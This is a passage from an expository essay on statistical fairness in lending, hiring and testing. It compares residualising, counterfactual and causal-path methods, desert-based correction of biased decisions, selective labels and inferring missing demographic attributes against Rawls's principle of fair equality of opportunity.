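| No hardship | No hardship | 16% | 0 | 12 |
| No hardship | Hardship | 4% | 20 | 32 |

All these gaps should be zero. The correction improves the comparison in nearly two thirds of pairs and makes it worse in the rest. In the last row, it increases the lead of the person with the easier childhood from 20 points to 32.

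Residualising on hardship itself, the ideal sensitive attribute that Johnson and colleagues have in mind, would close all the gaps, but residualising on social class would not. The current encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical case in which some families, scattered across all classes, invest heavily in their children's education. Read literally, Rawls's definition allows the resulting advantage, because it is unrelated to class. But his stated aim is that people with similar abilities should have similar life chances, and by that standard the children of less attentive parents have a complaint. A modeller who accepts this complaint needs to know what each applicant's parents did for them.

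The more closely an attribute describes a person's actual upbringing, the more likely it is to be correlated with talent or ambition as well. If a bank compared applicants only with their brothers and sisters, it would remove most differences in upbringing, but it would also remove the talent that siblings inherit in common and the ambition that their parents gave them all. An only child would always have a residual of zero. Even parental income may be correlated with talent, if gifted parents earn more and have gifted children. Equal average talent is easiest to believe for broad groups such as races and sexes, but the averages for these groups are the least informative about any one member's opportunities.

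### What the residual measures when a premise fails

In the general formulas for each case, k is a person's own hardship, d is the number of points lost per unit of hardship, and a subscript s marks a quantity that varies by group.

| Situation | Residual | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All the premises hold | c(t − τ) | Talent and ambition, compared with everyone |
| Average talent differs | c(t − τₛ) | Talent and ambition, compared with the person's own group |
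| Average ambition differs | c(t − τₛ) | The same, which is fair only if unequal opportunity caused the difference |
| Talent adds less to the score in one group | cₛ(t − τ) | Talent and ambition, multiplied by how well the group's schools develop them |
| Hardship varies within the group | c(t − τ) − d(k − kₛ) | Talent and ambition, mixed with the person's own good or bad fortune |

In every row except the last, the residual ranks members of the same group correctly. The original score does too, because subtracting the same number from everyone in a group doesn't change their order. Residualising adds only a comparison between members of different groups, and it is this comparison that depends on the premises.

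The estimate is therefore Rawlsian if the groups have equal average talent, disadvantage lowers the qualifications of every member of a group by the same amount, and the sensitive attribute captures each person's opportunities. These are factual claims, though some are nearly impossible to check. If the groups differ in ambition, the modeller must also make a moral judgement about whether their members should be held responsible for the difference. Rawls's wording suggests that they should, in which case residualising removes something he allowed to count.

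## Causal models of merit under fair opportunity

Treating a residual as a measure of talent relies on causal claims, such as how much a test score drops because of worse schooling. Researchers in causal inference write these claims as explicit models, which they can then use to answer questions about one person, such as what an applicant's test score would have been if she had been born into another class.

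### One applicant in two classes

Take the same test as before, and an applicant from the disadvantaged class who scores 70. A *causal graph* represents the situation with arrows from causes to effects:

class → score ← talent and ambition.

A *structural equation* gives the size of the effects:

score = 50 − 20s + 10t,

where s is 1 for the disadvantaged class and 0 for the advantaged one, and t is talent and ambition. This looks like a regression but makes a stronger claim. A regression describes the scores of the people who happen to be in each class. A structural equation also gives the score a person would have if her class changed and her talent and ambition did not. No arrow in the graph points to t, so t is a *background factor*.

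The standard method for such questions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors. A score of 70 in the disadvantaged class means that 70 = 50 − 20 + 10t, so t = 4.
2. Change the attribute, here by setting s to 0.
3. Predict again with the same background factors, which gives 50 + 40 = 90.

The 90 is her *counterfactual* score. If several values of t fit her record, the first step gives each a probability, and the third step gives a range of possible scores.

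Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction *counterfactually fair* if changing the attribute in this way would not change it. For a person with attribute s and qualification w, the condition is

P(Ŷ(s) = y | w, s) = P(Ŷ(s′) = y | w, s)

for every prediction y and every other value s′ of the attribute. Ŷ(s′) is the prediction the person would get after the three steps. Both sides have the same w and s after the bar because the definition compares a person with herself, not with somebody else who has the same record. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of John, whose predicted hiring score is 0.55 but would have been 0.48 if he were a woman, so the prediction is unfair.

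A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. A bank's files contain hardly any such variables, so Kusner and colleagues infer the background factors and predict from those.

### Why the residual reappears

Let a qualification follow the additive equation

w = g(s) + e,

where g(s) is the group's average and e is a background factor unrelated to s. Then e = w − g(s), which is the residual. The counterfactual qualification is

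w′ = g(s′) + (w − g(s)),

so the person has the same residual in both worlds. The fair-opportunity estimate, which uses only the residual, is therefore counterfactually fair under this model.

For additive models, Kusner and colleagues regress each qualification on the sensitive attributes and predict the outcome from the residuals. If the regression is linear, this gives exactly the fair-opportunity estimate. They acknowledge that Johnson, Foster and Stine had made similar arguments without causal models.

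Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and the admission test. The sensitive attributes were race and sex. The root mean squared error was 0.873 with all the features, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 with the residuals. A version that inferred one hidden factor, "knowledge", had an error of 0.929. These differences are little evidence about merit, since Kusner and colleagues believe that first-year grades are biased too. They also tested the ordinary models for counterfactual unfairness, but generated the counterfactual students with the knowledge model, so the result depends on that model being true.

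In the additive model, if e has the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, and statistical parity holds. A bank can check this, and the loan data fail the check because the four residuals are all different. Other causal models lead to other metrics. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to statistical parity in a graph with measurement error, but to equality of odds in a graph where the outcome affects who enters the sample.

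### Where the estimates part

The residual gives the wrong counterfactual if class and talent interact. In the earlier example of bad schools that hold back their best pupils, a pupil with t = 4 scores 14 in the disadvantaged group (6 + 2t) and would score 26 in the advantaged group (10 + 4t). Adding her residual of 2 to the advantaged group's average of 22 gives only 24.

A causal model gets this right if its equations are known, but they cannot be determined from scores alone. If t is spread symmetrically around 3, the equation 18 − 2t produces the same distribution of scores in the disadvantaged group as 6 + 2t. Under that equation, the pupil with 14 has t = 2 and a counterfactual score of 18. The equation can be rejected because nobody believes that talent lowers test scores, but that reason comes from outside the data. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally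 unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and recommend treating them as provisional conjectures.

The estimates also differ when the attribute and the qualification have a common cause. If gifted parents tend to rise into the advantaged class and to have gifted children, t might average 3 in the advantaged class and 2 in the disadvantaged class. The average scores on the original test would then be 80 and 50. Our applicant with 70 points has a residual of 20, which implies a counterfactual score of 100. But her t is 4, so she would have scored 90.

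Kusner and colleagues try to rule out this problem by requiring that any cause of a protected attribute also be protected. If race is protected, for instance, so is the mother's race. For Rawls's principle, this remedy is worse than the problem because it would make parents' talents a protected attribute and a child's inherited talent one of its effects. Predictions could then no longer reflect inherited talent, which Rawls explicitly allows to count.

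Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show that the usual assumptions in causal fairness require an attribute such as sex to be as good as randomised. For law school applicants, this means that the men who applied would have looked just like the women who applied if they had been born female. But some of these men would never have taken the admission test if they had been born female, particularly in the 1950s, when few women could go to college.

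The error can be large. Let t take the values 1 to 5 equally often in both classes, and let only people who score at least 70 on the original test apply. The advantaged applicants score 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the disadvantaged ones 70 and 80. The averages are 85 and 75, so the gap among applicants is 10 points, although disadvantage lowers each affected person's score by 20. Our applicant now has a residual of −5, so residualising treats her as below average and gives her a counterfactual score of 80 instead of 90.

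Fawkes and colleagues make the same point with an applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. Anyone who reaches law school despite that is probably exceptional, but the model compares her only with other disabled people who got that far. The model can be right only if changing the attribute would multiply everyone's chance of being in the sample by the same factor. A bank that has records only of its own borrowers has little reason to expect this.

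### The two predictors of Wang, Sridhar and Blei

Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, start from an ordinary model f(s, w) that imitates past decisions, such as those of an admissions committee. They then correct it in two stages. The "equal opportunity" predictor keeps the applicant's score and averages over the groups:

f_EO(w) = Σ f(s′, w) P(s′),

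where P(s′) is the share of group s′ in the population. This is the actuaries' discrimination-free price again and, in a linear model, the formal estimate. Despite its name, it corresponds to formal equality of opportunity.

The "affirmative action" predictor also replaces the score with its counterfactual values:

f_AA(s, w) = Σ f_EO(g(s′) + w − g(s)) P(s′).

To calculate it, the university fits the ordinary model and finds each group's share and average score. For each group it then adds the applicant's residual to that group's average, enters the result in f_EO, and averages the answers using the groups' shares. (The last line of the published algorithm uses the original score by mistake.)

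In a linear model, the fair-opportunity estimate is the formal estimate at a person's average education across the groups, weighted by group size. A member of s− with low education has an education of 0 in her own group and would have 0.667 − 0.182 = 0.485 in s+. Since s+ makes up 45 per cent of borrowers, her average is 0.45 × 0.485 = 0.218, and the formal estimate at that level is 0.455 − 0.30 × 0.218 = 0.39, as before.

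Education can only be 0 or 1 here, so a value of 0.485 is impossible. For a highly educated member of s−, the same calculation gives 1.485 in s+, which is also impossible. The residual step, which Wang and colleagues describe as a linear approximation, is a poor approximation in this example.

A better counterfactual uses the earlier assumption that talent and ambition have the same distribution in both groups and that the people with the most get high education. The highly educated members of s− are the top 18.2 per cent of their group, so they would certainly have high education in s+, where the top 66.7 per cent do. Members of s− with low education would have a 59 per cent chance of it. Putting these figures into the formula changes the estimates considerably:

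| Education | Group | Formal estimate | Fair-opportunity estimate | With the better counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | s− | 0.455 | 0.39 | 0.375 |
| Low | s+ | 0.455 | 0.535 | 0.455 |
| High | s− | 0.155 | 0.09 | 0.155 |
| High | s+ | 0.155 | 0.235 | 0.275 |

Both groups still average 0.335, but the estimate now differs from the formal one only for people whose education might have been different in the other group. The extra penalty for members of s+ with low education disappears, because they would have had low education in either group. I think this is a fairer reading of Rawls than the original estimate, although it depends on the same assumption about talent.

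Wang and colleagues illustrate their predictors with a simulated committee that favours men and a test on which women lose 2 points out of 100. A woman who scores 85 has a 67 per cent chance of admission, and a man with the same score has an 84 per cent chance. The first predictor gives both 77 per cent, and the second gives her 78 and him 76. (The average of 67 and 84 is closer to 76 than 77, so the published 77 may be slightly off.) The second predictor makes only a small correction for the test because the simulated disadvantage is small.

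They also used the American income records that Ghili and colleagues had studied, with race and sex as the sensitive attributes. Each gap in this table is the average change in the prediction, in percentage points, when everyone moves from the disadvantaged group to the advantaged one.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap with qualifications fixed | Gap with qualifications adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.6% | 2.5 | 16.2 |
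| Attribute-blind | 77.3% | 0 | 14.8 |
| Equal opportunity | 77.4% | 0 | 14.1 |
| Kusner and colleagues | 75.1% | −14.8 | 0 |
| Affirmative action | 77.1% | −9.1 | 0 |

No model has a zero in both columns, because a model must treat a woman differently from a man with the same record to give her the prediction she would have had as a man.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their two predictors are more accurate than others that meet the same criteria, but the evidence is weak. On criminal risk scores, each predictor was only as accurate as its rival. On German credit records, the affirmative action predictor was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the method of Kusner and colleagues, a difference of two people in a test set of 250.

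They also use a theorem to argue that the equal opportunity predictor is more accurate than a blind model, but the blind model had the smaller error on the loan data. The proof averages over groups as though they all had the same distribution of scores, in which case the two predictors would be identical.

### Allowed and forbidden paths

In the loan data, group membership can affect default directly or through education. A *path-specific effect* is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes along one path only. Moving from s+ to s− adds 10 percentage points to the risk of default along the direct path. It also lowers average education by 0.485, which adds 0.485 × 30 = 14.5 points along the path through education. Together, the two effects equal the actual gap of 24.5 points.

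The formal estimate blocks only the direct path, while the fair-opportunity estimate also blocks the path group → education → default. A modeller therefore allows this second path if they consider education legitimate and blocks it if they consider education suspect. Kusner and colleagues extend their definition to cover such choices. They discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women were rejected more often partly because they chose more competitive courses. They judge the path through course choice acceptable if applicants had control over that choice. A modeller sorting qualifications has to make the same judgement about upbringing and ambition, because a causal diagram does not show which paths are acceptable.

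Paths allow finer distinctions. In the earlier example of neighbourhood ratings, the groups differed by 19.7 points, of which 9.7 came from education. Johnson and colleagues' estimate removes the other 10, which in causal terms means forbidding group → neighbourhood → default but allowing group → education → neighbourhood → default. A modeller with records of ambition could also allow the part of education that ambition explains and forbid the part that comes from school funding.

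### When no predictor can do both

A modeller who has chosen the paths cannot always block the forbidden ones and leave the allowed ones intact, as Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. They require that the prediction not respond to the protected attribute along a forbidden path, and that it respond to an allowed qualification exactly as strongly as the real outcome does. If the forbidden path is the direct one, a predictor that meets both requirements exists if and only if the allowed qualification has the same effect on the expected outcome whatever the person's protected attribute.

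Suppose high education lowers the risk of default by 40 points in s− and by 30 in s+. A predictor that ignores the group must use a single figure, so it will be wrong for at least one group. If the effect is the same in both groups, the formal estimate meets both requirements. The theorem is about continuous quantities, but the same reasoning applies to differences between two levels.

The requirement is less strict for indirect forbidden paths. Edström and colleagues outline a proof that it is enough for one variable along the path to satisfy the condition or to lie off the allowed path. The modeller can then replace that variable in the prediction with a version that does not depend on the attribute.

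They also applied a neural network with adjustable penalties for violating each requirement to data simulated with and without an interaction. Stronger penalties reduced both violations when there was no interaction, but when there was one, they reduced the influence of the forbidden path without bringing the allowed effects closer to their true values.

How serious this is for Rawls's principle depends on why the effects differ. If education does less to help women repay because employers underpay them, a follower of Rawls has no reason to preserve the weaker effect, since it results from unequal opportunity. If the courses really teach different skills, both effects are part of merit, and any single figure for the effect of education misstates someone's merit.

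### Whether race, sex and class are causes

All these models assume that we can coherently imagine changing a person's race, sex or class while keeping something about the person the same. The statistician Paul Holland argued that there is "no causation without manipulation". *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) explains his argument that an attribute can never be a cause, because a cause must be something that a person undergoes. The effect is undefined unless we can say clearly what the alternative is.

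One reply is to manipulate how others perceive the attribute. For example, researchers can put different names on identical job applications and count the invitations to interview. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces this approach to Greiner and Rubin (2011). The method is good for detecting a prejudiced employer, but *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) stresses that the timing of a manipulation also matters. Changing the name on an application does not change the applicant's schooling, so the experiment measures the direct path, which formal equality of opportunity already forbids, and misses the childhood disadvantages that concern Rawls.

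Another reply, from Sen and Wasow (2016), treats race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which can be changed separately. Kusner and colleagues similarly treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each possible on its own even if nobody could make them all at once. This approach works well for class, because a government can give a newborn's parents money, move the family or pay for a better school, and Rawls's principle is about advantages of this kind.

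Class is the easiest of these attributes to imagine changing, but it is among the hardest to study because nobody assigns it at random. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) points out that biological sex is close to randomised at birth, so a comparison of men and women can estimate its total effect. Class, like race, depends on ancestry and social circumstances.

A deeper objection is that social categories cannot be separated from the rest of a person's life. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports Kohler-Hausmann's criticism that counterfactuals reduce race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. It also cites Hu's argument that causal theories of race involve "ineliminable substantive moral and political considerations". According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), if race and gender structure a person's whole experience, two people cannot differ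 in race or gender and be identical in everything else.

This objection is strong against the idea of one woman living two lives, but Rawls's principle only needs to compare different people who have the same talent and the same willingness to use it. A modeller can therefore read the counterfactual score of 90 as the score of an equally talented and ambitious person from the advantaged class. The objection still matters for ambition. If growing up as a girl helps form a woman's ambitions, a modeller cannot treat them as a background factor unaffected by sex.

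### Can the estimates do without counterfactuals?

Johnson and colleagues say that they avoid these difficulties. They use graphs only to show which variables are statistically independent, and they call treating a sensitive attribute as a cause "fraught with difficulties". In their view, causal analysis is used to assess whether the historical data are fair, while they assess only whether an estimate is fair. The counterfactuals of an estimate are trivial to calculate because the bank can change an entry in the record and rerun the formula.

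The formal estimate supports their claim, but the fair-opportunity estimate does not. Changing a low-education borrower's group from s− to s+ leaves the formal estimate at 0.455, and the bank can check this without asking how her life would have gone. The same change raises the fair-opportunity estimate from 0.39 to 0.535. That estimate stays at 0.39 only if the bank also changes her education to what it would have been in s+, which requires a counterfactual about the borrower rather than the formula.

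The bank can calculate the estimate from two regressions without causal assumptions, but it needs those assumptions to explain why the result is a fair estimate of merit. Johnson and colleagues leave it partly to causal inference to separate legitimate qualifications from suspect ones. They write that ideally one would estimate the causal effect of the sensitive attribute and remove it.

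## Biased outcomes and missing sensitive attributes in the data

Every estimate so far has assumed that the records include each person's group and an outcome that reflects merit, but often they include neither. A bank can see who repaid, but an employer may have only its own past decisions to learn from. If its managers turned away good applicants from one group, a model that accurately predicts those decisions will repeat their prejudice.

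Prejudice in hiring is harder to remove than the random bonus in the wine experiment. It doesn't change the outcome for applicants whom a fair manager would also have rejected, so it tends to harm the best-qualified applicants most.

### The decision an applicant deserved

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to recover the decisions that a fair employer would have made. They write Y for the actual decision and Y\* for the one that the applicant deserved, which nobody observes. Their method needs three assumptions:

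1. Among people with the same recorded qualifications, Y\* does not depend on the group.
2. Errors run one way in each group. Employers may reject deserving members of the disadvantaged group but never accept undeserving ones. They may accept undeserving members of the advantaged group but never reject deserving ones.
3. One of the qualifications, the *auxiliary variable*, helps to predict Y\* but does not affect how often employers make these errors.

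Suppose the auxiliary variable is whether an application is weak or strong. A fair employer would call back 20 per cent of weak applicants and 50 per cent of strong ones. Actual employers ignore 40 per cent of the deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and call back 10 per cent of the undeserving ones in the advantaged group.

| Application | Deserve a callback | Called back, disadvantaged group | Called back, advantaged group |
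|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 12% | 28% |
| Strong | 50% | 30% | 55% |

A statistician sees only the last two columns, but they are enough to work out the other one. In the disadvantaged group, employers call back the same fraction of deserving applicants at both levels. Strong applicants there get 2.5 times as many callbacks as weak ones (30 ÷ 12), so 2.5 times as many of them must deserve one. In the advantaged group, employers reject the same fraction of undeserving applicants at both levels. The rejection rates are 45 and 72 per cent, so the share of undeserving applicants among the strong must be 0.625 times the share among the weak. If τ₀ and τ₁ are the deserved callback rates for weak and strong applicants, then

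τ₁ = 2.5τ₀ and 1 − τ₁ = 0.625(1 − τ₀).

The only solution is τ₀ = 0.20 and τ₁ = 0.50. Writing D for the callback rates in the disadvantaged group and A for those in the advantaged group, the general formula is

τ_z = D_z(A₁ − A₀) / [D₁(1 − A₀) − D₀(1 − A₁)],

where z is 0 for weak applications and 1 for strong ones.

If the groups are equally large, a formal estimate fitted to the actual callbacks would give 20 per cent for weak applicants and 42.5 per cent for strong ones. The first figure happens to be right because the errors against one group and in favour of the other cancel out. The second is too low because prejudice lowers the callback rate for strong applicants in the disadvantaged group by 20 points, while favouritism raises it by only 5 in the other group. Removing group membership from the predictions is therefore not enough to recover merit from biased decisions.

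In practice, the deserved rates and error rates may vary with many qualifications at once. Putting observed rates into the formula can then produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Zhang, Ying and Miao instead model the two deserved rates and the two error rates as flexible curves that stay between 0 and 1, and choose the curves that make the recorded decisions most probable. The curves can become more flexible as the number of records grows.

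In a test on 4,000 simulated records, where Y\* was known, the method ranked a deserving person above an undeserving one 82 per cent of the time. A blind model did so 77 per cent of the time, and an ordinary model that used the group did so 60 per cent of the time. At predicting the actual, biased decisions, the ordinary model did best, at 77 per cent, and the method did worst, at 61 per cent. An employer that chooses whichever model best predicts its past decisions could therefore choose the one that is worst at ranking people by merit.

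### The résumé experiment

Zhang, Ying and Miao then applied the method to a 2004 field experiment. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had answered newspaper job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a Black-sounding or White-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got a callback 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with Black-sounding names. The auxiliary variable was résumé quality, which the experimenters had set at high or low, partly by adding experience, honours or skills.

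The new analysis estimates that employers made the wrong decision on 1.6 per cent of the résumés, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.36 per cent. The auxiliary variable barely affects this estimate. The names were assigned at random, so both groups deserved the same callback rate. If employers erred only against Black-named applicants and in favour of White-named applicants, the share of Black-named applicants wrongly refused plus the share of White-named applicants wrongly called back must equal the 3.2-point gap in callback rates. Each group had half the résumés, so the overall error rate is half the gap, or 1.6 per cent, whatever the deserved rate was.

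The auxiliary variable does help to show how much of the gap comes from discrimination and how much from favouritism. Zhang, Ying and Miao found hardly any favouritism towards White-named applicants, and their estimates of discrimination were also close to zero for many résumés. But for a cluster of about 100 to 200 résumés, nearly all for jobs as sales representatives, they estimated that a deserving Black applicant had about a 60 per cent chance of being ignored. They suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination. At the average callback rate, 200 résumés would bring only about 16 callbacks, so the 60 per cent estimate is probably imprecise.

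Each model also selected the same total number of applicants for callbacks. Of the Black-named applicants whom the proposed model selected, an ordinary model that used race rejected 65 per cent, and a race-blind model rejected 34 per cent. The race-blind model did fairly well because names were assigned to résumés at random, so the other features of a résumé carried no information about race, whereas in real applications they usually do.

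The third assumption is open to doubt even in this experiment. Zhang, Ying and Miao think the label "high quality" could not affect discrimination because employers never saw it, but employers did see the added honours and skills. An honour might persuade a prejudiced manager to take a Black applicant seriously. Discrimination would then be less common among high-quality résumés, and the ratios in the calculation would no longer cancel.

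The second assumption can also fail. Suppose employers in the earlier example also call back 5 per cent of the undeserving applicants in the disadvantaged group. The formula would then give deserved rates of 26.7 and 54.2 per cent instead of 20 and 50. Zhang, Ying and Miao describe the method as robust to mild violations and recommend repeating the analysis with different assumed error rates. The data cannot confirm the assumptions, but some patterns can refute them, such as a higher callback rate in the disadvantaged group among equally qualified people.

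### Why a deserved decision is only formally fair

The first assumption takes qualifications as given. In Williams's warrior society, the examiners judge strength accurately, so Y\* equals Y for everyone and the method finds no unfairness. Used alone, the method corrects employers' departures from formal equality of opportunity but does not correct unequal chances to become qualified.

Zhang, Ying and Miao allow a decision-maker to specify that equally qualified members of two groups deserve different rates, citing Rawls's difference principle as a possible reason, but the decision-maker has to supply the size of the difference. Residualising the qualifications after estimating the deserved rates would come closer to fair equality of opportunity. If 20 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 60 per cent of the advantaged group have strong applications, the average deserved rates are 26 and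 38 per cent. Residualising would give both groups an average of 32 per cent, with strong applicants at 56 per cent in the disadvantaged group and 44 per cent in the advantaged group. Combining the two methods corrects for both the managers' prejudice and the unequal schools, but it needs the assumptions of both.

The word "desert" comes from philosophers such as Joel Feinberg and David Miller. Rawls would have avoided it because he denied that the gifted deserve their success. But his followers can do the calculation without endorsing a theory of desert, because it requires only the standard that a fair employer would apply.

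### Outcomes known only for the people selected

An employer could avoid its managers' biased decisions by predicting job performance instead. But it sees job performance only for the people it hired, just as a bank sees repayment only from the people it lent to. Statisticians call such outcomes *selective labels*.

If a bank is stricter with one group, selective labels can make that group look less risky than it is. Suppose half the applicants in each group are reliable, with a 5 per cent risk of default, and the other half have a 25 per cent risk. A loan officer can tell the two types apart at interview but writes nothing down. He lends to everyone in s+ but only to the reliable applicants in s−. The recorded default rate is then 15 per cent in s+ and 5 per cent in s−, although the groups are identical. A formal estimate that weights the groups equally would put everyone's risk at 10 per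 cent, although the average applicant's risk is 15 per cent.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that fairness metrics can also miss a gap between groups when they are measured only on accepted applicants. The clearest case is the metric that Hardt and colleagues named "equality of opportunity", which compares approval rates among people who would repay. Among people already approved, that rate is 100 per cent in every group. A bank that approved 90 per cent of the people who would repay in one group and 10 per cent in the other would therefore appear fair if it used only the records of its own borrowers.

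A bank can try to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. For the gap between two groups in the share of people who would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀.

Here r is the share of a group that the bank rejects, and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among those people. Suppose the groups are equally likely to repay, but the bank rejects 20 per cent of group 1 and 50 per cent of group 0. If the predictions understate repayment by the same 10 points among the rejected in both groups, the measured gap is −0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03, so group 1 looks 3 points more creditworthy than group 0.

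To estimate the errors among rejected people, Valdrighi and colleagues give extra weight to accepted applicants whose records resemble theirs. This requires the bank to have accepted some such people, so their algorithm encourages it to lend occasionally to applicants it would otherwise refuse. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm achieved about the same fairness and performance as one given every outcome. However, it assumes that accepted and rejected people with the same records are equally likely to repay. The loan officer breaks that assumption by acting on what he learns at interview.

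### Tests that measure equal ability unequally

Measures of qualifications can also be biased. A test question shows *differential item functioning* if people with the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, a 40-question mathematics test might include ten questions about golf scores. If children from rich families answer each of the ten correctly 70 per cent of the time, and equally able children from poor families 50 per cent of the time, the rich children will score two points higher on average.

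Residualising the scores on class would remove those two points, but also any real difference in mathematical ability between classes. Replacing the golf questions would remove only the two points. A university that accepts real differences in ability as legitimate should therefore fix the test before it adjusts the scores.

The faulty questions are hard to find because nobody observes ability directly. Testers commonly compare people with the same total score and look for questions on which one group still does worse. This method can pick out ten golf questions among forty, but if every question favoured rich children to the same degree, the total score would contain the same bias and the method would miss it.

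Even when the comparison does reveal a difference, it does not explain it. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, describes a causal version of the test that Suk and Lyu published the same year. It asks how a person would have answered if they had belonged to another group, and separates two paths:

group → answer

group → ability → answer.

The direct path from group to answer is unfair because it changes the answer without changing the ability. The path through ability is permissible because the test should measure ability. According to Suk, the usual statistical test mixes the effects of both paths with those of any common causes of group and answer. The causal version can separate these effects only if the researcher has drawn the right graph and can justify calling the path through ability permissible.

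Fair equality of opportunity makes that justification harder. Suk uses socioeconomic status as an example of the group, and a child's ability in mathematics depends partly on which schools the parents could afford. A follower of Rawls would object to that part of the second path. "Ability" here means developed skill, not native talent, so even a test without faulty questions measures a qualification that may be suspect.

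### When some people's groups are missing

Correcting an estimate of merit also requires the sensitive attribute, at least for past borrowers. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, distinguish records that lack the attribute for everybody, often because the law restricts its collection, from records that lack it for some people, who may have chosen not to give it. For example, only 14 per cent of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta, and job applicants may hide their sex when the other sex dominates the field.

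The simplest response is to fit the model only to people whose group is known, but these people may not be typical. In the loan data, 225 of the 450 members of s− with low education defaulted. If 112 of these defaulters declined to state their group and the bank dropped them, the default rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. Members of s− would then look safer than equally educated members of s+, whose rate is 0.40, and the correction would go in the wrong direction.

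Lindholm and colleagues developed a neural network that can learn from records in which the protected attribute is missing. It uses only the permitted features to predict a price for each possible value of the attribute, and to predict the attribute itself where it is missing. The insurer then averages the prices with fixed weights, as in the discrimination-free formula. On synthetic data, the network did much better than a model fitted only to complete records, whether or not the values were missing at random. Its advantage was larger when more values were missing. The network still needs the true attribute for part of the portfolio.

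Other methods use no sensitive attributes and instead try to improve results for the people a model serves worst. Wang, Yin and colleagues call this "Rawlsian fairness", after the difference principle, but warn that the worst-served people may just be the ones the model misclassifies. Fair equality of opportunity compares people from different starting points, so a method without data on those starting points cannot test it.

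### Deliberately noisy records

People may be more willing to reveal their group if nobody can be sure their answer is true. *Randomised response*, a technique from the 1960s, uses a chance device to decide whether to record each person's true answer or another one. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) uses this technique to calculate the discrimination-free price. A trusted third party holds the noisy attribute, and the insurer supplies claims and other features without seeing anyone's group.

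Suppose that in the loan data each borrower's group is recorded correctly with probability π = 0.8. At both levels of education, the gap in default rates between the recorded groups shrinks from 10 points to 4.9, because each recorded group includes some members of the other group. The coefficient on education is −0.335, compared with −0.30 in the full regression and −0.35 in the blind model. Including the recorded group without correcting for its errors therefore removes only 1.5 of the 5 points that come from using education as a clue to the group.

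If the bank knows π, it can undo the noise on average. Of the 600 borrowers with low education, the noisy records would put about 390 in s− and 210 in s+. The true number in s− is

(0.8 × 390 − 0.2 × 210) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 450,

and the same calculation recovers their 225 defaults. With real samples the answer is less exact, because dividing by 2π − 1 magnifies every chance error. The corresponding factor in the error bound of Zhang, Liu and Shi is 1.25 when π = 0.9, 2.5 when π = 0.7 and 10 when π = 0.55.

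If π is unknown, it can be estimated from *anchor points*, which are combinations of other features that make a person's group certain. The share of people with these features who are recorded in the right group is an estimate of π. When π is close to one half, underestimating it does much more damage than overestimating it.

The correction is enough for the formal estimate, but the fair-opportunity estimate also needs the true group of each new applicant. A member of s− with low education should get 0.39, but the bank would assign 0.535 if the noisy record lists the applicant as s+. With π = 0.8, this would happen to one applicant in five.

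### Inferring race from names and addresses

American lenders and researchers who have no record of race often infer it. The standard method, *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, combines census figures on surnames with census figures on neighbourhoods. As Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, explain, it uses the formula

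P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area).

Suppose an area is 30 per cent Black and 70 per cent White, and 0.6 per cent of Black people and 0.2 per cent of White people have a certain surname. Then 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 per cent of residents are Black and have that surname, and 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 per cent are White and have it. A resident with that surname therefore has a 0.18/0.32 = 56 per cent chance of being Black.

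The formula assumes that surnames are unrelated to area among people of the same race. This assumption fails where families of similar origins live close together. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out names held by fewer than 100 people. The resulting errors are related to race. The correction for randomised response cannot remove them, because it assumes the noise is unrelated to a person's other records.

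Estimating race from names and addresses can hide discrimination even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 50 per cent chance of being Black, given their names and addresses, and a bank approves 20 of the 50 who are Black and 40 of the 50 who are White. An analyst who counts every applicant as half Black and half White will find an approval rate of 60 per cent for both races and miss the true gap of 40 percentage points. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite a proof that this weighted method always understates the gap if Black people are less likely to get a loan than White people with the same names and addresses.

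Their remedy is to use the outcome, such as whether the bank granted the loan, as another clue to race. They tested it on 1.46 million mortgage records from five eastern states. The records are anonymous, so the standard method had to infer race from area alone, and it did especially badly for Black and Hispanic applicants. The new method estimated approval rates much more accurately, but it first had to learn from some records that included race.

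Inferring race also makes merit harder to estimate. If a bank infers race only from an applicant's area and also treats the area as a suspect qualification, the regression can hardly separate the effect of race from the effect of area. Adding surnames helps only to the extent that they distinguish between people of different races who live in the same area.

### What the law lets a lender record

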